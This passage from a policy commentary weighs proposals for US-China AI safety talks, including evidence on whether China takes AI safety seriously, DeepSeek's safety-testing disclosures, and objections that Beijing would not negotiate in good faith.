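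Outside Concordia AI, recent advice on the US-China talks tends to favour starting small. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend exchanging technical best practices without negotiation and keeping export controls and open-source policy out of the talks. Citing the stalled meeting of 2024, they also want technical experts to join senior officials in each delegation. Choosing the Chinese officials is complicated. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan suggests the industry ministry for industrial standards and the foreign ministry for international governance.

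### Does China take AI safety seriously?

All of these proposals assume that China wants to reduce the risks. Zhou, Ng and Tse argued in The Diplomat that China has the desire and expertise to help, citing its rules on generative AI, its safety research and its experts' concern about frontier AI.

Tse made the case again in a 2025 *Time* op-ed titled *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* He was answering Americans who say the United States need not bother with safety because China doesn't. He pointed out that Xi had led a Politburo study session on AI, that China's national emergency plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics, and that regulators require safety assessments before generative AI reaches the public. Regulators had also removed more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules, and the number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year.

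This is good evidence that the Chinese state regulates AI actively. It is weaker evidence that the state is concerned about catastrophe, since a product can break the rules without posing a catastrophic risk. Concordia AI's newsletters are more guarded than the op-ed. For example, Concordia AI pointed out that the AI clause added to China's Cybersecurity Law in 2025 created no new duties for developers.

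Company behaviour also gives reason for doubt. In December 2024, DeepSeek was among 17 Chinese companies that promised rigorous testing and more transparency. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* later complained that the company had not said clearly whether it safety-tested its V3.2 model, and asked what this implied about China's seriousness. Transformer did not think V3.2 was dangerous, but worried that a later model might be. Concordia AI's own research found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release over the past year, according to a column in Jewish World Review.

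Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations goes much further in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He argues that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and that only a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls will change its calculations. China's dismissal of a slowdown is consistent with his view, but it does not show that Beijing is unusually insincere, because Trump rejected one too.

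The best reply to McGuire's objection is that the United States could benefit from talks without trusting Beijing. As the Carnegie Endowment argued before the May summit, people can misuse a powerful model to cause harm anywhere, whichever country built it. Carnegie accepted that scepticism about official talks was appropriate, but still wanted AI on the agenda. Washington could benefit from a warning about a stolen or malfunctioning model even if Beijing sent it purely out of self-interest. McGuire's objection is much stronger against agreements that require each side to hold back, because a government that cheated could gain an advantage. Tse's response protocols would be such an agreement. They would need a way to check compliance, but neither he nor either government has described one yet.
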